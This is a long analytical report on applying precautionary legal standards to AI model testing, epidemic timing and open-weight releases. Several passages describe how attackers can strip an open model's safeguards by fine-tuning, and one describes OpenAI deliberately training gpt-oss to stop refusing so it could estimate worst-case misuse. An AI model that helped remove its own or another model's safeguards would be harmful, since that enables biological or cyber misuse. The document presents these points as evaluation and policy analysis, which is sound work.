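*A Precautionary Tale* uses Per Sandin's scheme, which divides precautionary rules into four elements: a threat, uncertainty about it, an action and a command. Suppose a fish farm wants to treat its salmon with a new chemical, and some biologists suspect that it will stop the bay's rare crabs from breeding. The threat is the loss of the crabs, and the uncertainty comes from two laboratory studies with conflicting results. The action might be to keep the cages away from the breeding grounds, which would cost $50,000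 a year.

Principle 15 rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay but doesn't otherwise require anyone to act. The government can't put off moving the cages merely because the biologists disagree, but it can still refuse because the cost is too high or because a cheaper measure would protect the crabs equally well.

### Two other versions

The climate convention of the same year goes further by recommending action as well as ruling out the excuse. Under Article 3(3), in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, countries "should take precautionary measures" against the causes of climate change. Cost matters under the article because climate policies should bring global benefits at the lowest possible cost. A government can therefore reject an expensive way of cutting emissions, but the article still gives it a reason to look for a cheaper one.

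The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets a lower threshold. It requires that somebody has identified potentially dangerous effects and that a scientific evaluation can't determine the risk with enough certainty. The damage need not be irreversible, but scientists should evaluate its reversibility along with its extent, persistence and delay. Reversibility is similarly one factor among several in Article 7(2) of the AI Act.

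The European Commission then requires governments to keep their measures proportionate and consistent with those taken in similar cases. Governments must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and review the measures as scientists learn more.

### Telstra v Hornsby

An Australian court examined the standard closely in 2006. Telstra, a telephone company, wanted to put two antennas on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor mobile coverage. Residents feared that the radiation would harm their health, and Hornsby council refused permission. Telstra appealed to the court, which could make the decision afresh (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006, *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*).

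The judge, Brian Preston, held that the precautionary principle applies only if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. Preston's *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (2017) lists eight factors for assessing the damage, including its geographical scale, how long it would last and whether people could manage it. Another is reversibility, which includes the time, difficulty and expense of reversing the damage. The time and expense are close to the period and budget in the measure *s*(*T*, *C*).

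For the second condition, Preston required "considerable" uncertainty about a scientifically plausible threat. Scientists are never fully certain, so if any uncertainty were enough, the condition would exclude nothing. If scientists are fairly sure that the damage will happen, the government should prevent it and doesn't need a special principle to justify doing so.

Once both conditions are met, the burden of proof shifts to the project's developer. The decision-maker must assume the threat is real unless the developer shows that it is absent or negligible. If the developer fails to show this, the project may still be approved, because the assumed damage is only one consideration and social and economic benefits may outweigh it.

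Telstra never had to carry that burden because the court accepted expert evidence that the antennas "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The first condition was therefore not met, and Preston found no logical basis for refusing permission. His account of the burden of proof is about what would have happened if the evidence had been different.

The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel objected that the plausibility requirement leaves communities to bear any risk that scientists haven't yet found credible, even though precaution was supposed to guard against such surprises. Preston replied that nobody could choose a sensible precaution against a scientifically implausible threat, short of banning a project whenever somebody alleges one. He seems right about the antennas, but his reply is less convincing for a new technology that few scientists have had time to study.

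Schuijers (2023) reports in *Responding to Ecological Uncertainty in the Context of Climate Change* that later Australian courts have followed the two-condition test. But she doubts that the burden of proof shifts, because the principle applies only when there is uncertainty, and a developer can hardly prove then that the risk is negligible. She thinks it is more accurate to say that the principle lowers the standard of proof for the person who warns of the harm.

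### Reading "or" as "and"

Suppose a faulty AI scheduling system stops every train in a country for four days. Nobody is hurt, but businesses lose $3 billion, and the operators and their insurers later repay them in full. This damage meets the standard of "serious or irreversible" because it is serious, even though it is reversible. If the standard required damage to be both serious and irreversible, a government could wait for certainty before addressing the fault.

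Suppose a chatbot puts the wrong name in a wedding toast. The damage is trivial, but it is irreversible because the couple can't hold the wedding again. Read literally, "serious or irreversible damage" includes this case, because damage only has to be one or the other. It also includes the lost afternoon in Sunstein's tennis example, so the literal reading sets practically no threshold.

Courts have avoided this result without changing "or" to "and". Schuijers reports that in Australia the principle doesn't apply when harm is trivial or easily reversible. Measures must also be proportionate, so a misspoken toast could justify only a very minor precaution. OpenAI separately requires that harm be severe, which excludes the toast more directly.

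### Applying the standard to an AI model

A capability test shows only what a model can do. Suppose 14 of 20 biology students complete a difficult step in growing a virus with a model's help, compared with 5 of 20 without it. For this to lead to an epidemic, someone would still have to want to cause one, get past the model's safeguards and complete all the other steps.

Whether the test result counts as a threat depends partly on how likely a threat has to be. One Australian court took "threat" to mean a likelihood or probability, which the students' results alone can't establish. But the Supreme Court of Victoria included any risk that isn't far-fetched or fanciful, even an extremely unlikely one. The result would probably be enough under the second reading if biologists could describe a credible path from that step to a release. Preston accepts a theoretical risk as plausible if researchers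 have worked it out rigorously and at least a minority of the scientific community supports it.

An untested model is a harder case, because if only a test can reveal the threat, a developer could avoid the standard by not testing. In a 2022 case about a mine's waste storage and the Tasmanian masked owl, the court held that an official had to decide whether the threats were serious or irreversible, not just identify them. An AI developer under a similar duty would at least have to look at the evidence it already had. If its previous model had helped 10 of 20 students, the developer would have a plausible reason to expect the same or worse from a more capable one.

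The uncertainty condition is usually easy to meet, because nobody knows how many people would misuse a model or how far they would get. The condition matters more for ordinary faults. If an agent has deleted a customer's files in all five tests, the developer has to fix it and can't treat the fault as a question of precaution.

The burden of proof depends on the legal system. European law treats drugs, pesticides and food additives as dangerous until the business that wants to sell them has done the scientific work to show otherwise. For most other products, consumers or public authorities have to demonstrate the danger. The European Commission allows a precautionary measure to shift this burden to the producer, but only case by case.

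There is a good argument for shifting the burden of proof to AI developers when the harm would be irreversible. They have the model, its training records and as much time as they want, whereas outside evaluators may get less than a week. But Schuijers's doubt applies here too. No number of clean results can prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so a developer required to prove this could never release anything. It would be more realistic to require developers to show that the remaining risk is small, using safeguards and limits on access as well as test results.

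Testing can count as a precautionary measure. The European Commission cites funding a research programme as an example of such a measure, and one factor in the *Telstra* judgment is whether people could reduce the uncertainty at a reasonable cost and in a reasonable time. Whether a test is cost-effective depends on the alternatives. If a $3 million test and a $200 million delay would each halve the chance that a dangerous model reaches the public, the test is a much better choice.

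Precaution may also allow a project to begin while people are still learning about its effects. In 2015 a Queensland court let the Adani Group start work on a coal mine without critical information about its effects on nearby springs, provided that the company monitored the springs and adapted. Schuijers reports that later modelling predicted more damage to the springs than the permitted limit, and the state barred the company from starting underground mining until it showed that it was meeting its conditions. The state could still intervene because that stage of the mine hadn't started. A developer that first releases a model to a few users keeps a similar chance to stop, as long as those users can't cause the full harm on their own.

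The standard is less helpful to a tester who has twenty plausible threats and time to examine only three. All twenty may cross the threshold, and Principle 15 doesn't rank them. Preston adds that more significant and more uncertain threats call for greater precaution. This gives a rough order, but the tester would still need something like the formula *d* × *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* to choose among them.

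### The debate over precaution for AI

Applegate's *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* describes the core of precaution as restricting a technology with uncertain but potentially serious effects until the uncertainty is largely resolved. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, took a similar position on AI in a March 2023 open letter. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the risks are manageable.

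Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued in a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that the precautionary principle holds back progress in AI. They wanted governments to assume instead that most innovations are beneficial and to deal with problems as they arise. Their approach relies on learning from problems after deployment, which is a weakness when the harm is irreversible.

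Cass Sunstein makes a more fundamental objection in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). He argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require precaution against any possible harm, forbid both acting and not acting, because most decisions carry risks on every side. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* gives the example of the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, which covers any threat of harm to health or the environment. Sunstein calls weak versions such as Principle 15 sensible.

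If a developer releases a model that finds security flaws in software, criminals may use it to break into hospital computer systems, but if the developer withholds it, hospitals may not find their own flaws before criminals discover them by other means. A rule against every possible harm would forbid both choices.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that the risks on the two sides are often far from equal. Its example is saving energy instead of drilling for oil offshore, which avoids a possible catastrophe at no appreciable risk. Spending an extra week testing an app for editing holiday photos is similar. This answers Sunstein where one side is nearly free of risk, but that isn't true of the security model.

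Sunstein's own solution, proposed in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), is a narrower rule called the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. This is the economists' argument for waiting, written as a legal rule. For example, the developer of the security model could give it only to hospitals and software companies for the first 60 days. The developer would lose some sales but could still decide whether to release the model more widely.

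The narrower principle often avoids paralysis because it requires precaution only against irreversible harms, and only when the precaution is worth its drawbacks. It doesn't remove every conflict. If criminals break into a clinic outside the programme during those 60 days and publish its patients' records, the delay has also contributed to an irreversible harm, so the developer still has to compare the two losses.

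Sunstein (2006) proposes a companion principle for catastrophes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. He argues for precautions against the worst case, partly because politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later.

### The law's model cases were slow

None of these versions singles out fast harms. Preston identifies the 1985 Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer as the first treaty that the precautionary principle explicitly influenced. Many of the Australian cases concern species that logging might gradually destroy, such as the tree geebung, which has to grow back from seed. Preston's court says governments should also consider long-term threats and the cumulative effects of many separate decisions.

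The European Commission treats a long delay between exposure and damage as a reason for precaution. The delay makes it harder for scientists to prove the cause, so governments more often have to act without proof. They also have to act at the time of exposure, although the effects may not appear for ten or twenty years. De Sadeleer similarly thinks prevention matters most for damage that is irreversible, or too "insidious or diffuse" for victims to address through lawsuits.

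Speed can still matter indirectly. Preston's factors include whether people could manage the damage, so an epidemic that spreads too fast for hospitals to cope would count as more serious. But a slow harm that nobody can manage would too. A developer that chose its tests by Principle 15 would have as much reason to look for a fault that permanently damages people's hearing over ten years as for one that does the same damage in a day.

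## Epidemics, exponential spread and late detection

An epidemic usually begins with so few patients that nobody recognizes a new disease. By the time doctors do, each day of delay does more damage than the one before. An epidemic started with an AI model's help would follow the same course, which makes it the clearest example of a harm that developers can't wait until after deployment to learn about. The evidence on response times comes from ordinary public health, mostly from Covid-19.

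### Growth by doubling

If an epidemic starts with one case and the number of cases doubles every *D* days, the number after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = 2^(*t*/*D*).

With a doubling time of 3 days, one case becomes 1,024 after 30 days and 32,768 after 45. Each week of delay multiplies the number of cases by 2^(7/3), or about 5. A delay from day 7 to day 14 adds only about 20 cases, while a delay from day 38 to day 45 adds about 26,000. Growth slows once many people are immune or start avoiding one another, so the formula describes only the early stage.

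Doubling also limits what extra staff can achieve. Suppose a city's health department can trace and isolate the contacts of 500 patients. If cases double every 3 days, they exceed that capacity on day 27. Hiring ten times as many tracers would delay that point by only ten days.

A poison doesn't multiply, so the amount released limits the harm it can do. Suppose a fault at a cannery leaves a toxin in 2,000 cans of soup, and shops sell 50 of them a day. Each week of delay before the recall puts another 350 cans into people's kitchens, in the fifth week just as in the first. The soup may kill people sooner than an infection would, and their deaths are just as irreversible. But the number of poisoned cans never grows beyond 2,000, and a late recall still saves everyone who hasn't opened one.

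### How late people noticed Covid-19

Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021), in *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, estimated when the virus that causes Covid-19 first infected someone in Hubei, the Chinese province where doctors found it. Mutations accumulate at a fairly steady rate, so the team could use the differences between 583 virus genomes from China to date their most recent common ancestor to about 9 December 2019. The first infection must have come earlier, because some early chains of infection had died out and left no trace. The team simulated 1,000 epidemics to estimate how much earlier.

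Their main estimate for the first infection is about 4 November. It moves to about 17 November if the earliest case is taken from the scientific literature rather than from newspaper reports of November cases. Doctors described the first patients in late December, roughly five to eight weeks after the estimated first infection. Roberts, Rossman and Jarić (2021), in *Dating first cases of COVID-19*, used a different method and also estimated 17 November, with a margin of error reaching back to 4 October.

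This could have happened without anyone being careless. Pekar and colleagues estimate that about four people were infected on 17 November and nine on 1 December, and in their simulations hospital admissions don't rise until the middle of December or later. Steady doubling every 4.1 days, the median in the simulations, would have produced nearly 100 cases by 1 December, but growth among a handful of people is erratic, so a constant doubling time is a poor guide to the first few weeks. By the start of January about 1,000 people in Wuhan had caught the virus. The authorities closed the city off on 23 January, some four weeks after doctors had recognized the disease and 80 days after the likely date of the first infection.

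### What a week's delay cost

Several teams have estimated how many people would have lived if governments had acted sooner. They use real data to work out how fast the virus was spreading each day, then simulate the epidemic with the same slowdown starting earlier. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, did this using county records of infections and deaths and data on people's movements. According to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections*, they found that starting on 8 March instead of 15 March would have avoided 53 per cent of the country's confirmed cases up to 3 May, and 73 per cent of those in the New York area. If cases double every 3 days, the simple formula for moving the whole curve back a week gives 80 per cent, which is fairly close to the New York estimate.

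The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* estimates that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48 per cent. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a separate model and gives a reduction of about 74 per cent for one week earlier and 93 per cent for two.

| Place | Source | Deaths avoided by acting one week earlier |
|---|---|---|
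| United States, to 3 May 2020 | Pei and colleagues | 32,335 (49%) |
| New York area, to 3 May 2020 | Pei and colleagues | 16,950 (78%) |
| England, to 1 July 2020 | UK Covid-19 Inquiry | About 23,000 (48%) |
| England, to 1 June 2020 | *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* | 34,385 (74%) |

The two English estimates cover nearly the same deaths but differ by more than 11,000, which suggests how uncertain each one is. Even so, models from other countries also show large effects. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, cites one for China in which acting five days late leads to 351,874 cases and acting five days early leads to 40,991. Cases that doubled about every 3.2 days would grow by the same factor over ten days.

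All these models assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when fewer of them knew anyone who was ill. *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health review of the preprint by Pei and colleagues, adds that their model lumps different measures together and applies mainly to densely populated areas. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* provides some contrary evidence. It compared real regions instead of simulating them, and found that the timing of an order generally shifted the peak of the epidemic by only about a day, though the effect was considerably stronger in regions that acted late. The date of the peak is a different measure from the number of deaths, so this result doesn't directly contradict the table.

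The option-value argument favors waiting when a government will soon know more. But during an outbreak, waiting can be the irreversible choice. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that governments sometimes do best to hold a measure in reserve while they learn about a disease, but that a fast-growing epidemic leaves practically no time for this. Governments have to learn beforehand, and testing an AI model before its release is one way to do some of that learning.

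### A vaccine in 100 days

The first person to receive a Covid-19 vaccine outside a trial got it on 8 December 2020, more than eleven months after doctors recognized the disease. The vaccines were effective, but they came too late for people who had already died. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimate from official death counts that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year.

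The 100 Days Mission is an international plan to make a vaccine available within 100 days of the recognition of a new threat (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, 2024). The study found that such a vaccine could have saved more than eight million people during the Covid-19 pandemic, 4.8 million of them in lower-middle-income countries, according to *100 days to save eight million lives* (2024) from CEPI, the coalition behind the mission. According to VaccineNation, the figure rises to about 11 million if countries also invest in factories and health systems.

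The 100 days begin at recognition, so the mission does not address the five to eight weeks before it. A vaccine on that schedule also cannot contain a fast epidemic by itself. In theory, 1,000 cases doubling every 3 days would exceed the world's population in ten weeks. If people kept apart enough to stretch the doubling time to 20 days, the same 1,000 cases would grow to 32,000 by day 100, and the vaccine would arrive in time for nearly everyone. The estimate of eight million lives also assumes that countries imposed the same restrictions they actually did.

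### Timing and probability

The arithmetic of doubling shows what happens if an attack succeeds, but not how likely that is. In the formula for ranking harms, an epidemic has a large *L* and a small *r*, but evidence about the probability *p* has to come from elsewhere. Even the arrival of an infectious disease doesn't guarantee an epidemic. About 70 per cent of the outbreaks that Pekar and colleagues simulated died out, typically after infecting a single person.

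*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave each up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that stood in for the skills of concern, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

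Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Too few people in either group succeeded to show that AI is useless to a beginner. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further on average, and reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a model they chose after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

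As a rough calculation of what this could mean for *p*, suppose the chance of a deliberate epidemic is 1 in 1,000 a year without the model and rises in proportion to success on such tasks. Multiplying that chance by 1.4 adds 4 in 10,000 a year, and multiplying it by 2.62 adds 16 in 10,000. At the bottom of the range, the model adds no risk. Both assumptions are very uncertain. The second is doubtful because the trial separated and simplified the tasks and left out much of what a real project would involve. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models specialized for biology make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI.

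The trial also complicates the case for testing before release. It took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after it ended, whereas outside evaluators often get a few days with a new model. In that time they can ask it written questions about biology. But Hong and colleagues conclude that high scores on such questions may overstate how much a model would help a beginner in the lab, so a developer that relies on them may withhold a fairly harmless model. In the earlier worked example, wrongly failing a safe model did less harm than passing a dangerous one, so overstating the risk is better than understating it. Withholding a safe model is still a serious mistake if it would have helped doctors.

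### How much time better surveillance could buy

If doctors took seven weeks to notice Covid-19, perhaps governments should pay for faster detection and worry less about testing AI models. One promising method is to sequence all the genetic material in a city's sewage, which can reveal a virus before anyone knows to look for it. *Metagenomic Sequencing for Surveillance of Food- and Waterborne Viral Diseases* describes a study that used an older technique and found that norovirus peaked in sewage several weeks before the local hospital reported an outbreak. *Untargeted longitudinal ultra deep metagenomic sequencing* reports an unexpected detection of bird flu.

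In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the cost of detecting viruses by sequencing sewage. They analysed 481 sewage samples from four earlier studies and compared the amount of viral material with the number of people infected at the time. For a virus like the one behind Covid-19, the most favourable study implies that it would cost $144,000 a year at one site to detect the virus by the time 1 per cent of people have caught it, and $1.98 million a year to detect it at 0.01 per cent. In a city of a million people, these levels are 10,000 infections and 100. If infections double every 3 days, the extra $1.8 million a year brings detection forward by about 20 days.

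In the least favourable study, detection at 0.01 per cent costs over $1 billion a year, probably because sewers and laboratory methods differ so much. Enriching the samples for a list of known respiratory viruses lowers the most favourable figure to $69,100, but may make the system worse at finding viruses not on the list.

Wuhan has about 11 million people, so 0.01 per cent of its population is 1,100, which is about how many people the virus had infected by the start of January. A system that sampled the whole city's sewage at that sensitivity would have raised the alarm at about the same time as doctors did. Sampling at a treatment plant that served only the worst-affected district might have detected the virus earlier.

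Faster detection also does not speed up the rest of the response. In Wuhan, four weeks passed between recognition of the outbreak and the closing of the city, long enough for cases to multiply more than a hundredfold if they doubled every 4.1 days. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* states that by 13 March 2020 the true number of cases was clearly several times higher than earlier estimates, but the mandatory lockdown did not begin until ten days later. The Inquiry thinks earlier, milder restrictions might have shortened that lockdown or made it unnecessary. If governments learned to act within days and had sensitive detectors in enough places, an epidemic might no longer spread faster than they could respond. Testers could then reasonably give epidemic risks a lower priority, but nobody has yet built such a system on the scale required.

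### Spending on defences instead of tests

A stockpile of vaccines protects people from an epidemic whatever its cause, while testing an AI model can reduce only the risk added by that model. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an epidemic that would kill 5 million people, and a stockpile would prevent a tenth of those deaths. The stockpile would save 10,000 lives a year on average. Now suppose a new model would add 0.04 percentage points to the yearly chance, and a test has a 50 per cent chance of catching the danger and keeping the model off the market. The test would save 1,000 lives a year on average, a tenth as many as the stockpile.

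Including costs changes the comparison. If the stockpile costs $300 million a year and the test costs $3 million, the stockpile saves about 33 lives per million dollars and the test saves about 333 in its first year. If the model added only a hundredth as much risk, the test would save about 3 lives per million dollars, and the stockpile would be much better value. The objection therefore applies to some models but not others, and a government can't tell which without some evidence of what the model can do.

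The two kinds of spending don't always compete. A developer's testing budget couldn't pay for a national stockpile, and a health ministry usually has no access to an unreleased model. A government that funds both an AI testing centre and a public health agency does have to choose between them, and it should consider that many defences cover only some diseases. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine*, for example, models a stockpile that countries would start using once deaths passed a set threshold. Such a vaccine could save months of development time in an outbreak of a virus related to the one behind Covid-19, but not in an influenza outbreak.

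One clear advantage of defences is that they don't depend on anyone controlling the model. A vaccine works just as well if the attacker used a different company's system or a copy that its developer can no longer switch off.

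## Released model weights and disclosed capabilities

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests to the model. Such models are called "hosted" or "closed". In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to copy, run and modify. Nobody can recall those copies, so the release is the irreversible step, and it may come years before any harm.

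### What a developer can do after a release

Suppose that eight months after a developer releases a model, a researcher finds that with some extra training the model can write software that stops hospital infusion pumps. Nobody has attacked a pump yet. If the model is hosted, the developer can block such requests that afternoon, search its records for anyone who has already made one, and withdraw the model if the block fails. If the developer published the weights, 40,000 people may have copies. The developer can post a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to install it. Only the pump manufacturer can now prevent the harm, and it needs nine months to update every pump.

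Anthropic has used its control over its hosted Claude models to respond to misuse. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company found people using the models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that developers who publish weights give up these options permanently. Users can remove an open model's safeguards and run it on private computers that nobody monitors.

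Losing control of a model's weights matters less when the harm comes from an honest mistake. If the tax chatbot in the first section had been an open-weight model, some accountants would have been running their own copies, but most would have installed the correction because they wanted accurate advice. Someone planning an attack would rather keep the dangerous version. Publishing the weights therefore lowers *r*, the share of the damage that people can prevent or repair, mainly for deliberate misuse. Developers may need to test an open-weight model before release for capabilities that they could safely learn about after deployment in a hosted model.

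### Stolen weights and published findings

A thief who copies a closed model's weights also puts them beyond the developer's control. Fewer people get the model than if it were published, but the developer may not know that anyone has it. The weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, so a test just before release comes too late to show how well the developer should have guarded them. OpenAI requires strong security while it develops a model at its High level, and may test a partly trained version if it expects the model to pose a severe risk before release.

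Findings and methods can also be impossible to take back once disclosed, because readers may remember or copy them. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an example from October 2026. Firefox's developers had published the code for security fixes before users received them. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

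Nobody can unpublish such a fix, but attackers can't use it against users who have installed the update. Firefox's developers can therefore reduce the danger by delivering updates sooner. A method for making a model more dangerous may remain useful for much longer. OpenAI's researchers faced this problem when they made one of their own models more dangerous to test it. They published a general account of the work because they judged that openness about the process was worth the small amount of help it might give an attacker, but they did not publish the modified weights.

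Testers therefore need to decide who will see their results before they publish anything. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, they can tell the software company first and publish after it fixes the flaw. A report that a model has a dangerous capability is harder to handle, because defenders learn about the danger but other developers also learn that the capability is achievable.

### Testing what an attacker could make from the model

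A test of a hosted model can include its filters and monitoring, but people who download the weights can run the model without them. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, releasing an existing model's weights can require a new assessment if the earlier reports no longer apply, and evaluators should include fine-tuning in their tests if OpenAI will publish the weights.

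The framework also treats the result of any one-time test as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance. If they find a better method two years after a release, the developer can retest a hosted model and restrict it, but can no longer restrict published weights. A developer that plans to publish therefore needs a wider safety margin.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open models, adopted a similar policy in December 2026. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), approval to host a model does not automatically allow the company to publish its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation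 and loss of control:

- DeepSeek can publish a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open model.
- A model that matches or exceeds the strongest open model needs further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval.
- If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek can publish it only with documented evidence that it is safely below the company's red lines.

DeepSeek also turns off its own service's safeguards when it tests models whose weights it may publish. These tests show what people could do with a model as downloaded, but testers would have to fine-tune it to learn what it might do after people modify it.

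### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing unsafe requests, then trained one version further in biology and another in cybersecurity. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, and with three open models from other companies.

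The extra training clearly helped in biology, but the modified model beat o3 on only one of four tests, by a single point, and remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than an open DeepSeek model. The training made little difference in cybersecurity, where no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

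OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the decision to release the weights. The first was whether attackers could raise the model to the High capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already performed about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss.

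The first answer may be too reassuring. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get further. The comparison with other open models is probably too alarming, because the team gave those models no extra training and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made the decision under its own rules, without outside oversight. They add that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing comparable tests. This is a good reason to want common standards, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's answer was wrong.

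### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer could also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training. To see whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI trained without this reduction. The two models did about equally well in biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect.

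O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had more success by filtering out text related to biological threats before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training, on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), and showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request.

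The two results are compatible, since removing nearly all the relevant text is a much stronger measure than halving some of it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also far smaller than gpt-oss, and a larger model may be able to infer more of the missing information. Filtering is promising because it doesn't depend on controlling copies of the model, but a developer still has to test whether it has worked before releasing the weights.

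### How far open models lag behind closed ones

If an open model will soon match a closed one, testing the closed model may achieve little. Several groups have measured the lag.

| Source | What it measured | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
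| AISI | Cyber capability | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber capability | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI measures general capability with an index that combines many standard tests. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Open models lagged by four months on average, or by six if they had to score strictly higher than the model they were catching up with. Epoch AI thinks the true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

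AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the simulation as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer tests of this kind.

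These figures show how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones, but open models may take more or less time to catch up with today's closed ones. AISI notes that some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has recorded came in April 2026 from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and that open models may not repeat those jumps on the same schedule. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test.

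### What a test of a closed model is worth

Suppose a test shows that a new closed model would help criminals do an extra $60 million of damage a month, so the developer gives it only to companies that defend computer systems. Five months later, somebody publishes an equally capable open model. The restriction has prevented $300 million of damage, but criminals now have the capability.

Those five months are also an adaptation buffer. If the defenders repair enough flaws in that time to halve the damage, they prevent another $360 million in damage over the following year. More than half of the test's value then comes from those repairs. If the defenders can't prepare in time, the test mostly postpones the risk.

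Developers of open models also learn from tests of closed models which capabilities to look for. DeepSeek's third tier depends on this, because the company has to know what the most capable closed models can do before it can tell whether its own model has reached their level.

A government with a small testing team might do better to examine the next leading open model than another closed one. If the team misses a danger in a closed model, the developer can restrict access later, but nobody can do this for an open model. Open models also seem to get less testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*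 notes that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly leave out open models.

A government needs the developer's cooperation to test an open model before its weights are published. After publication, it can test the model without anyone's permission, but it can only warn people about any dangers it finds.

### The marginal-risk argument

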